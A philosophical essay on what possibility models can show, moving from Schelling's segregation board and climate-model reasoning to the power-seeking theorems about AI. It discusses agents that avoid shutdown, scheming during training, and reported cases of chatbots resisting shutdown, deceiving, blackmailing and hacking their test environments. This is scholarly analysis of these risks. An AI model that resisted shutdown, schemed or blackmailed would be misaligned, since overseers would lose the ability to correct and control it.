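Philosophers who write about possibility models often discuss one that the economist Thomas Schelling devised to study segregation. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, describes the version in Schelling's 1978 book. The player draws an eight-by-eight grid on paper and scatters dimes and pennies over it, leaving some squares empty. The dimes and pennies represent two groups of people. A coin's neighbours are the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonal ones.

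A coin counts as content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The player moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continues until none remain. Schelling invited readers to try other thresholds.

A third is a low threshold. A coin with eight neighbours can stay where it is with three of its own kind and five of the other, even though its kind is outnumbered. But each move can force other coins to move. Suppose a dime moves away from another dime that had six neighbours, two of them dimes. The dime left behind now has one dime among five neighbours, or 20%, so it has to move too. The first dime may also displace a penny near its new position. A penny there with two pennies among its six neighbours could stay before, but the dime's arrival reduces that share to two in seven, or about 29%.

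Schelling reported a very strong tendency towards sharp segregation under various rules and starting positions, and Sugden found the same with a computer program. But segregation is not inevitable. If dimes and pennies alternate across the whole board, like the colours of a chessboard, every coin has enough neighbours of its own kind and none moves. Even a coin in the corner has one out of three. The preferences in the model are therefore compatible with a fully mixed city, but coins that start out scattered seldom arrive at one.

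In Schelling's model, mild preferences produce sharp segregation without strong racist preferences or systematic discrimination. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, describe the model's contribution as undermining the belief, which many people had held, that neighbourhoods divide this sharply only because of one of those two causes. The model doesn't show that mild preferences explain the segregation of Detroit, because discriminatory lending, which it leaves out, could have produced a similar map.

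### Credible worlds

Sugden starts from ordinary induction to explain why a model made of coins on a board should change anyone's mind about cities. Someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and Buffalo will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden regards the observed cities as natural models of Cleveland. He thinks an invented city can serve the same purpose, provided we can see it as a city that could have existed, given what we know about how the world works.

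Sugden compares such a model to a realistic novel. Readers don't expect the events in the novel to have happened, but they object when someone acts out of character or when a historical novel contains an anachronism. The plot may need only a middle-aged Englishman, but the novelist still has to give him a name, an age and a home, and Frank, 48, from Ipswich will do. Similarly, a modeller has to choose some layout for the streets, and can use a grid if nothing important depends on it.

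To be credible in this sense, a model needs assumptions that fit together naturally as well as being logically consistent. If people in a model calculate brilliantly in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another, Sugden suspects that the modeller picked the assumptions to get the result. The assumptions also have to agree with what we know about causes in the real world. Schelling's do, in Sugden's view, because psychological and sociological evidence suggests that many people have at least mild preferences about who their neighbours are. The energy wheel would fail this second requirement. Sugden admits that he cannot give a complete account of credibility and offers these as criteria that have guided his own modelling.

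He also considers whether a result is robust, meaning that it survives changes in the assumptions. His other main example, George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, shows why robustness needs checking. Owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every sale could benefit both sides.

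Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between zero and $2,000. At a price of $1,000, only the owners of cars worth up to $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same reasoning applies at every other price, so no cars are sold.

The market no longer collapses if the worst car is worth $1,000 to its owner and the best is still worth $2,000, even though buyers know no more about individual cars than before. At a price of $2,000, every owner is willing to sell. The average car is worth $1,500 to its owner and $2,250 to a buyer, so every car can be sold. Akerlof's model still supports the claim that hidden information *can* destroy a market in which every trade would be worthwhile. Sugden concludes more broadly that, other things being equal, trade shrinks as information becomes more unequal, but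 this example suggests that his conclusion has exceptions.

Sugden points out that robustness checks alone support conclusions only about models. If segregation also appears on boards made of triangles or hexagons, we have learned more about boards but not about cities. Applying the model to real cities requires judging that the model city is credible, and Sugden relies heavily on that judgement. Since real cities show the same pattern as the board, he thinks the model gives some reason to believe that people's preferences cause segregation in real cities. This is a stronger claim than saying that preferences could cause it.

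### Learning from minimal models

Grüne-Yanoff argues for a weaker conclusion, which he thinks needs much less support. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, he calls a model minimal if it does not resemble the world, does not have to obey natural laws and does not isolate any real causes. He counts Schelling's model as minimal because Schelling declared the coins to be neighbours without trying to show that the board was like a city.

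Grüne-Yanoff holds that people learn from a model when it justifies changing their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. He has in mind hypotheses about what is necessary or impossible, such as "segregation cannot arise without strong prejudice". If a model presents a credible situation in which segregation arises without strong prejudice, confidence in that hypothesis should fall.

The Hawk–Dove game in biology, which goes back to work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973, has a similar use. Some biologists had explained restraint in animal fights by its benefit to the group. In the game, animals of equal strength compete for a resource worth, for example, 4 points. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 10 points. Doves give way to hawks and share the resource with other doves.

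A hawk that meets another hawk averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3, while a dove that meets a hawk gets 0. Doves therefore do better when nearly everyone else is a hawk, and they spread until hawks are down to 40% of the population. Selection in this game acts only on individuals, so restraint can evolve without selection between groups. We would need evidence about red deer to know whether it did so in them.

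In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, Roberto Fumagalli (2015) rejects the idea that anyone can learn about the world from a minimal model. He objects that defenders of this idea have not explained which features of such a model would justify a change of mind. He argues that learning about a real system requires additional information or presuppositions about that system.

Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, also questions the definition of a minimal model. If a minimal model must lack every resemblance to the real system, there may be no minimal models, since almost any model resembles almost any system in some way. If it is enough that the modeller has not established a resemblance, Fumagalli thinks the question of whether we can learn from minimal models becomes trivial, presumably because an unexamined resemblance could then justify the learning. Fumagalli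 also notes that Grüne-Yanoff himself accepts that minimal models cannot support hypotheses about particular real situations without empirical information.

Whether a model has to resemble the world depends on the belief it is meant to refute. The belief that a group logically cannot form a sharp pattern unless its members want one is refuted by any consistent model in which a group does so, even if the model has no link to the world. But a model can refute the belief that real people with mild preferences would never sort themselves so sharply only if the coins that represent them behave enough like people. Readers accept that they do because they already know that people dislike being heavily outnumbered and can move house.

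This knowledge is the kind of additional information Fumagalli asks for. Grüne-Yanoff also allows for it by requiring the situation to be credible. Fumagalli therefore seems right that the board alone could not change a reasonable person's mind about cities, but Schelling's readers also had this knowledge. Knuuttila and colleagues suggest that a long controversy in economics comes from the same ambiguity, with the two sides disagreeing over whether certain models establish economic possibilities or only mathematical ones.

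A physical model needs a link to its target as much as a mathematical one does. Evans and Thébault contrast the walking oil droplets with laboratory analogues of black holes. Observable features of the laboratory system correspond to observable features that a black hole should have, so under the right conditions the laboratory system can stand in for the black hole. The droplets' visible motion corresponds to parts of de Broglie's theory that nobody can observe, so the droplets cannot stand in for electrons.

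Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff have since classed these cases as modal modelling, the use of models to find out what is possible or necessary. In their chapter of the volume edited by Knuuttila and colleagues, they ask modellers to decide which kind of possibility they are claiming before they try to justify the claim, because different kinds may need different support. They also argue that an idealisation that would make a description of the actual world inaccurate need not undermine a claim about how the world could have been.

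Their conditions for drawing such a conclusion, as Suzuki and Sugawara report them, are that the scenario is coherent and that competent people with the relevant background knowledge find it plausible. The verdict therefore depends partly on the discipline of the people judging, and economists and sociologists could disagree about the same board.

Suzuki and Sugawara apply the idea to linguistics. Their example also shows that much depends on how the impossibility claim is worded. Some linguists hold that nobody could acquire complex grammar without innate constraints specific to language. A language model that acquires it without such constraints is a counterexample. But critics point out that these models train on thousands of times more language than a child hears. The models therefore do not refute the narrower claim that, without those constraints, a child could not acquire complex grammar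 from the language a child hears.

Verreault-Julien gives how-possibly explanations the form "possibly, p because q", where "possibly" applies to the whole claim, including the "because". In Schelling's case, p is sharp segregation and q is mild preference. People already knew that segregation was possible, since many cities had it, so the model bears on whether mild preferences could cause it. If nobody has ever observed p, the model's user must also give some reason to think that p can happen at all.

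### Possible until someone refutes it

Climate researchers are in this harder position when they ask how hot or dry the world could become. The philosopher Gregor Betz contrasts two rules for deciding which scenarios they should treat as possible:

- Modal inductivism accepts a scenario only when someone has positively shown that it is possible, by showing that it is consistent with what we know.
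- Modal falsificationism accepts every scenario that someone has put forward, until someone shows that it conflicts with what we know.

Inductivists and falsificationists can draw different ranges of possible rainfall changes from the same models. David Stainforth and colleagues published results from one collection of models, in which the change in average Mediterranean rainfall ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. An inductivist who trusted the models would report that range, while a falsificationist would also include a 40% fall unless someone could show that it was inconsistent with the evidence. Stainforth and colleagues expected further work on the models to widen such ranges, and regarded this one as a lower bound on the maximum uncertainty.

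Betz (2009) argues in *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* that the third report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change implicitly followed modal inductivism, and that this method is severely flawed. The method can miss surprises. The ozone hole over Antarctica surprised researchers in the 1980s, and a list of verified possibilities from a decade earlier would probably have left it out.

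Falsificationism has the opposite problem, because its list of possibilities may be endless. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz concedes that climate science cannot find a robust upper bound on future warming under this rule. He does not count this against the rule, and concludes that emissions should fall even more drastically than people were then proposing. A critic could equally conclude that the rule counts too many scenarios as possible. Betz's conclusion about emissions also needs a principle for acting on unrefuted dangers, such as the precautionary principle, which the rule does not supply.

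Looking for a way out of the dilemma, Betz later recommended a richer vocabulary than the single word "possible" (*Varieties of Possibility*, 2009). In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he sorts scenarios into three groups. Verified possibilities have been shown to be consistent with background knowledge, verified impossibilities have been shown to be inconsistent with it, and possibilistic hypotheses have been put forward but not shown to be either. Falsificationists count these unsettled hypotheses as possibilities, while inductivists do not. "Not ruled out" covers both the unsettled hypotheses and the verified possibilities, so a listener cannot tell which is meant.

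Betz himself puts the results of climate models among the unsettled hypotheses. He thinks the models cannot verify that a scenario is possible, because they contain assumptions that everyone knows to be false. He doesn't think they can show that a scenario is impossible either, because the evidence is consistent with too many different models. Their value lies in suggesting scenarios that nobody had thought of.

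Joel Katzav is more hopeful. He argues that a model can be false in many details and still capture the basic way the climate works. He calls an outcome a real possibility if the laws and mechanisms the model captures would bring it about in roughly our circumstances, and nothing we know excludes it. The word "roughly" leaves a lot to judgement, but this standard is much closer to physical possibility than merely requiring that nobody has refuted the outcome.

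Other researchers think that talk of possibilities discards information. In *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) opposes replacing probabilities with bare possibilities. The climate panel's practice lies between these positions. Its fifth report gave a range of 2.6 to 4.8°C for warming by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The range covered the middle 90% of model results, but the panel called it only "likely", meaning a probability above 66%, to allow for uncertainty that the models left out.

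The choice of rule matters a great deal to anyone who says that an outcome is "not ruled out". Under falsificationism this is easy to say, since usually neither a disaster nor its absence has been refuted. The philosopher John Norton complains that deriving possibility from ignorance lets people assert possibilities "where prudence would dictate silence". Verreault-Julien discusses a stricter notion of epistemic possibility, under which a scenario is possible only if what we know gives it some support.

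The choice between inductivism and falsificationism also affects who bears the burden of proof. Inductivists expect the person who warns of a danger to show that it is possible, while falsificationists expect the person who denies the danger to rule it out. Under falsificationism, a model can easily be superfluous. If nobody had ruled out an outcome before the model appeared, the model cannot be the reason it is not ruled out now, though it may have described the outcome in more detail.

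### A test for possibility models

Four questions help to decide whether a model has shown that something is possible in the world, and they apply to models of power-seeking as much as to Schelling's coins:

1. Which impossibility belief does the model target? "Sharp segregation requires strong prejudice" is definite enough for a model to refute. "Nothing can go wrong in the housing market" is not, because it leaves open what would count as going wrong.
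2. Did anyone hold that belief? Many people did in Schelling's case, and some biologists did in the case of animal fights. If nobody did, the model may still make a mechanism easier to understand, but it corrects no mistake about what is possible.
3. Could the assumptions all hold together in the world? Each may be realistic separately. There are enormous animals and there are animals with slender legs, but a gazelle ten times as tall, long and wide would weigh a thousand times as much and stand on bones with only a hundred times the cross-section. Every square centimetre of bone would carry ten times the load, and the legs would break.
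4. Does the result survive changes to the assumptions? It need not survive every change, since one realisable case is enough to establish a possibility. But nobody can realise an idealised case exactly, so the result has to hold in cases near it that the world could contain. Sugden found segregation at every setting he tried on Schelling's board, whereas the complete collapse of Akerlof's market disappears once the worst car is worth half as much as the best.

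## Do the power-seeking models show that catastrophe is possible?

A possibility model has to refute a belief that something is impossible. The best target for the power-seeking models is the belief that a machine would resist shutdown only if it had a survival instinct like ours. In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes LeCun's view that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador among the critics who attribute the fear of power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism.

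The agent at the fork can shut down for good or continue to a choice between two end states. It has no instincts, only a list of rewards, and it chooses the option with the highest one. If shutdown is worth 2 and the end states are worth 3 and 1, it stays on to get the 3, although nothing in the list refers to survival. This one example is enough to show that an agent without a survival instinct can still resist shutdown.

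LeCun and Zador could still be right about the machines people actually build, since an argument with a bad step can have a true conclusion. Their claim that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate is also consistent with the theorems. But LeCun's remark about goals overlooks that a machine may serve the goal we set for it by keeping itself switched on.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes this point without any mathematics. He had described a test in which a chatbot learned that a company was about to shut it down, and had concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked him whether the chatbot had a survival instinct. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. His original remark is open to LeCun's complaint,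 but this reply answers it. The researchers who ran the test had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered, which is about as close as a written instruction can come to the fork's single list of rewards.

The fork also passes the rest of the test for possibility models, as long as it is used to support only a small claim. Its assumptions can all be true at once in the real world, because a programmer could write such an agent in an afternoon. The result also holds under small changes to the model. If the end states are one step further away than shutdown, the agent still continues whenever its discount factor is above 2/3, and an agent that didn't discount future rewards would continue even if shutdown were worth 2.9. So it is possible, in the ordinary sense, for software to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct.

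No theorem was needed to show that a machine could seek power without being programmed to. Omohundro's remark that a machine plays no chess while it is off is enough to refute the belief that a machine would resist shutdown only if it were built to. A reader who answered Jason Crawford's *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* compared the situation to gravity, since people expected unsupported things to fall long before anyone had the equations. The theorems added that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions, but a defence of the models that claims only possibility doesn't need that result.

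### From the off switch to disempowerment

An agent can avoid being shut down without taking anything from anyone. Thorstad calls the first objection to the theorems premise shifting. The theorems most naturally support the claim that an agent with goals disastrous for humanity would probably resist shutdown. This helps answer the suggestion that we could simply switch such an agent off, but it gives no reason to expect agents with disastrous goals in the first place. To supply that reason, the argument needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

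Thorstad tries two ways of getting from the theorems to this claim. The first is that an agent keeps its options open by taking as many resources as it can. But Gallow has argued that removing humans might leave an agent with fewer options, and an agent that values options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems are already about power. But in their sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

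In fairness, Turner and colleagues make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and they offer the step to taking resources from others only as a conjecture. But the fork also gives the agent control of its own off switch, because continuing is one of the available actions. Turner and colleagues write that agents of the kind they study would generally stop us from deactivating them "if physically possible". An engineer would most want to know whether it is physically possible, and the model assumes that it is.

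Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap one step earlier. Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever those goals are. Sharadin considers two kinds of account, from the philosophical literature, of what it takes for an action to promote a goal. One appeals to the probability of achieving the goal, the other to how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports Bostrom's premise and that accepting either undermines it.

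An example shows why the definition matters. Suppose a machine is counting the grains of sand on a beach, and has a 90% chance of finishing if it simply keeps counting. If it first tries to seize the world's computers, people have a 30% chance of stopping it for good. If they fail, it has a 99% chance of finishing, so its overall chance is 0.7 × 99%, or about 69%. The attempt promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but sets it back compared with simply counting. Whichever comparison is used, having more computers would help with the counting.

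Other philosophers have drawn much more hopeful conclusions from the idea that some things help with almost any goal. On a common reading of Kant that Sharadin cites, people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they all have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. A machine that was weaker than everyone else put together might have the same reason. This fits Tarsney's finding, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

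Thorstad's and Sharadin's objections concern what a wide range of agents would do or have reason to do. A defender of the models could reply that a claim of possibility needs only one agent with one dangerous goal, such as Bostrom's machine that cares only about the digits of pi. But this reply assumes the dangerous goal. The only support for such a machine is then Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that it could exist in principle, and the theorems about options no longer support the claim.

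### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks whether the danger the theorems describe would be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave.

Suppose Dreamland has eight states, and by continuing the agent can reach only two end states, A and B. The agent is perfectly patient, so only the state where it settles matters, and all ten rewards are different. Across all the ways of assigning the rewards, each state gets the highest one equally often, so the highest reward is in Dreamland in 8 out of 10 arrangements. With a single shutdown state, the agent shut down in only 1 out of 3. Dreamland therefore reverses the majority, even though nothing outside it has changed.

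Defenders can accept this result, but then building a large enough Dreamland and teaching agents about it would be a remedy. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer. If the agent values all eight states equally, it has only three outcomes to rank, and the share goes back to 1 in 3. But the count then depends on which states the agent treats as different, which the diagram doesn't show.

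Defenders could add that most goals people would give a machine concern the world outside it. The difference between A and B matters to an agent that has to deliver parcels, but the differences between dreams do not. This is plausible, and it probably explains why Dreamland sounds like a trick. But it is a claim about which goals machines will have, and the theorems had seemed not to rely on such claims.

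Dreamland makes no difference to bare possibility, because the agent still stays out of it in 2 of 10 arrangements. If Dreamland had 998 states, the agent would stay out in 2 of 1,000, and no finite number of states would bring the share to zero.

### Values that nobody was likely to have

Counting arrangements of rewards helps predict an agent's behavior only if the agent could easily have ended up with a different arrangement. Thorstad takes this to be the most natural reading of the theorems. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown has such values by luck, because slightly different training could have given it the same rewards in a different arrangement.

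Thorstad applies this reasoning to himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions. Helping is best in 6 of them, and a crime is best in the other 18. With nine crimes on the list, a crime would be best in 90% of the arrangements. But a longer list doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't make all these arrangements equally likely.

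Machines don't have an upbringing, and a defender may doubt that training does the same job. Krakovna and Kramar's result helps the defender because they count only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. But they too assume that training picks among those goals at random. Thorstad thinks an intelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

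Thorstad supports this with a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model can recognise the reasons against the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could carry the plan out.

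In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) had already treated moral understanding and moral motivation separately, and held that anyone who expects motivation to fail must argue that it will. He also describes a "wise fool" problem. The models treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity, yet simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a partial reply, since a very capable agent could in principle understand our reasons and not care about them. Thorstad also complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about the agents' designers. He thinks the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement.

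### Counting networks

The same doubt about counting came up in a debate over neural networks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticized an argument from a later report by Carlsmith. The argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards. It holds that a wide variety of goals could lead a system to scheme, but only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well without scheming, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

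Belrose and Pope parody this argument by applying it to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to match answers to questions is about 430 million digits long. The network trained on 992 questions. Counting only the ways that answer those correctly shortens the number by only about 4,300 digits, and practically all of the remaining ways get most other questions wrong. By this reasoning, we would expect the network to fail on new questions, but such networks do learn to add.

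The bad networks exist, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding networks for doing poorly on data outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Some had parameters quite close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5% on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that all outcomes are equally probable unless we have a reason to favour some of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem with this rule. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. This probability is undefined until we specify how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if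 we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Several people defended counting in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that it is a mistake to count functions, meaning ways of matching answers to questions. He proposed counting settings of the network's internal numbers instead. Simpler functions correspond to more settings, so this count would lead us to expect networks to generalise. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued that a preference for simplicity doesn't favour good goals, because "pick a goal at random" is a shorter recipe than one that specifies helpfulness. He added that an AI able to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so its answers wouldn't reveal the goal.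 Byrnes accepts that this argument assumes the AI can already scheme.

Hubinger's correction seems to defeat the parody, but it makes the counting much harder. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, replied that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to make the argument. The May 2026 post compares the problem to biology. Most DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet natural selection often produces legs. The post concedes that counting gives some evidence about AI goals, but argues that this evidence should get less weight the further the counting is from how training works.

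Turner applied this criticism to his own power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing his two papers on the theorems. He also regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems because of a mistake about reward. The agents in the first paper maximise reward by definition. Turner argues that in modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network, which doesn't imply that the finished network tries to get more reward.

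On his website, turntrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame". He still finds the theory in the second paper beautiful, and thinks that this paper, unlike the first, might apply to realistic agents. He says that by September 2024 he had become less pessimistic about technical alignment, and that most of the risk he still sees comes from misuse.

In his essay, Turner doesn't claim that every kind of AI is safe, and he explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time on the outcomes it achieves, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea because it might well produce an agent with broad aims.

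### Models without people in them

A crude model can help settle an argument if it contains the things the argument is about. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson illustrate this in *Extinction Risks from AI* with an example in which Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that the rocket is aimed at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. A model with inaccurate numbers could still help them assess Bob's argument, but only if the Moon moves in the model.

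Kovarik and colleagues apply this to the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They break down a typical argument for it and work out what a model would need in order to assess each step. The table lists their conditions beside the fork.

| What the model needs | An example that lacks it | Does the fork have it? |
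|---|---|---|
| A real attempt to describe the subject accurately | Chess as a model of a medieval war | No, it is only an illustration |
| Human concepts that are more than labels | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" | No, it has no human concepts |
| Surroundings that the agent can alter or dismantle | An online conference venue with fixed furniture | No |
| An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game in which boats can crash | No |
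| Some way around restrictions on the agent | A copy of the Earth built in the game Minecraft | No, its few actions are fixed |
| Strategies that experts can find and prove nearly optimal | The real world | Yes |

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the fifth condition with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without such orders, or rub out the chalk. The last condition differs from the others because a model that fails it could still be useful for experiments, though not for proofs. The fork clearly meets only this condition. The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares comes somewhat closer to meeting the others, since its agent can take resources from regions where humans live.

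These conditions come from one argument for extinction. Another argument might need a different list, though Kovarik and colleagues expect much of theirs to carry over. They also note that nearly every condition makes a model harder to solve, so a model that met them all might be too complicated to prove anything about. Experiments might require building ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the risk of extinction from AI.

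If no solvable model can represent the danger from AI, the absence of a convincing model is poor evidence that AI is safe. But in that case the models people have already solved don't represent the danger either, so the existing theorems don't prove that extinction is possible.

Kovarik and colleagues hope that researchers can divide the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. The fork could then help answer one of these, whether an agent can have a reason to stay on without valuing survival for its own sake. Other models would have to cover the people, the resources and the physical switch. Researchers would still have to show that the assumptions of all these models can hold together, because assumptions that are realistic separately can be impossible in combination, as with the parts of the giant gazelle.

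### Amodei's more moderate version

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the view that an AI takeover cannot happen and the view that it is inevitable. By his account, people who hold the first view say that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning murderous, because there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from. This is close to what LeCun and Zador argued. Amodei responds with behaviour that developers have seen in AI systems, including deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments. These cases refute the belief that trained systems simply do as they are told more directly than the fork does.

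The classic argument for the second view, as Amodei tells it, is that developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, gaining power helps with all of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general. It then does so in the real world, at the expense of humans. Amodei calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for definitive proof. He thinks it rests on a hidden assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they first learn from, and that later training seems to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal.

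Amodei does accept what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the pessimistic position. AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and more capable models could do more damage. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Amodei says none of these is exactly power-seeking. He denies that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk with a measurable probability.

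This version extrapolates from behaviour that developers have observed to more capable systems, and doesn't depend on the theorems. The extrapolation is its weak point, because the behaviour that Amodei describes came from systems that could not have disempowered anyone.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man. Mowshowitz argues that the classic argument doesn't need a single narrow goal, because power is useful for any goal, or complicated set of goals, that it doesn't directly contradict. The argument also doesn't need an agent that judges actions only by their consequences, since an agent that tries to be virtuous could also conclude that it is good to become more powerful. Mowshowitz expects the psychological complexity of today's models to disappear as they become more capable. He describes Amodei's position as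 the "extremely modest and obvious claim" that things could go wrong, rather than that they will or probably will.

Mowshowitz is right that an agent with many goals can still have a use for power. But Thorstad grants the same point about money, and it doesn't tell us how far such an agent would go to get power. That depends on whether its other motives really do disappear. Mowshowitz compares AI to people who become very advanced in one field, but the comparison is at best suggestive, because a chess champion may play ruthlessly and still have ordinary scruples away from the board. A commenter on the same post made a better criticism of Amodei. Those who expect a very capable AI to act single-mindedly have argued for this at length, so it is unfair to call it a hidden assumption, even if the argument fails.

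### Retreating from "likely" to "possible"

A defender who claims only that catastrophe is possible can accept much of this criticism. Dreamland, the old lady and the adding network all concern how often something would happen, but one case is enough to show that it is possible. Goldstein and colleagues found networks that did well in training and failed on everything else, but they had to search for them deliberately. Someone who knew only that such networks exist would not know whether ordinary training was likely to produce one.

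Retreating in this way therefore concedes the main point of these objections. In Carlsmith's argument, for example, every premise would still be possible if the three about power-seeking had a probability of 1% each and the other three 80% each, but the overall probability would be about one in two million.

The premise-shifting objection and the conditions set by Kovarik and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because they concern what the models contain. A model with no people in it can't show even one case in which an agent could disempower people.

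The models support the possibility of shutdown avoidance far better than the possibility of human disempowerment. Bales and colleagues separate the reasons to think AI systems might seek power from the reasons to think they might obtain it and that this could lead to catastrophe. The theorems address whether AI systems might seek power, in a technical sense of power. They take the agent's abilities as given and include no human opponents who might stop it or later take back control.

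Amodei makes another argument that AI could take control. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to work far faster than everyone else. He thinks it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and points out that people have had the same fear about human countries such as Nazi Germany. The theorems don't help us assess this argument, which depends on what such a country could do against determined resistance and whether anyone could build its equivalent in a data centre.

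## Do trained AI systems satisfy the models' assumptions?

The agents in the theorems have a fixed goal, plan far ahead and choose well among the options available to them. The most capable AI systems today are large language models, which companies train first on huge amounts of text and then by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. Many now work as agents that use software tools to carry out whole jobs. Nobody built them to satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so only experiments can show how closely they do.

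### Stable goals

An agent in the possibility models ranks outcomes the same way every time. A cycle in an agent's preferences, like the one that kept Omohundro's driver going in circles, is a sign that it has no such ranking. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for cycles in 20 language models by offering each a choice between two tasks and then having it work on the one it picked. More capable language models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. For example, the language models preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, but a preference for explaining concepts is very different from a goal that would lead a machine to resist shutdown.

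A model's preferences also depend on its task, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would trade outcomes at the same rate in every task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions. The models mostly kept the same broad order of outcomes across tasks. But the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change that large, a model that valued one life in the first region as much as two in the second while writing an essay could value it as much as about five while writing a news article.

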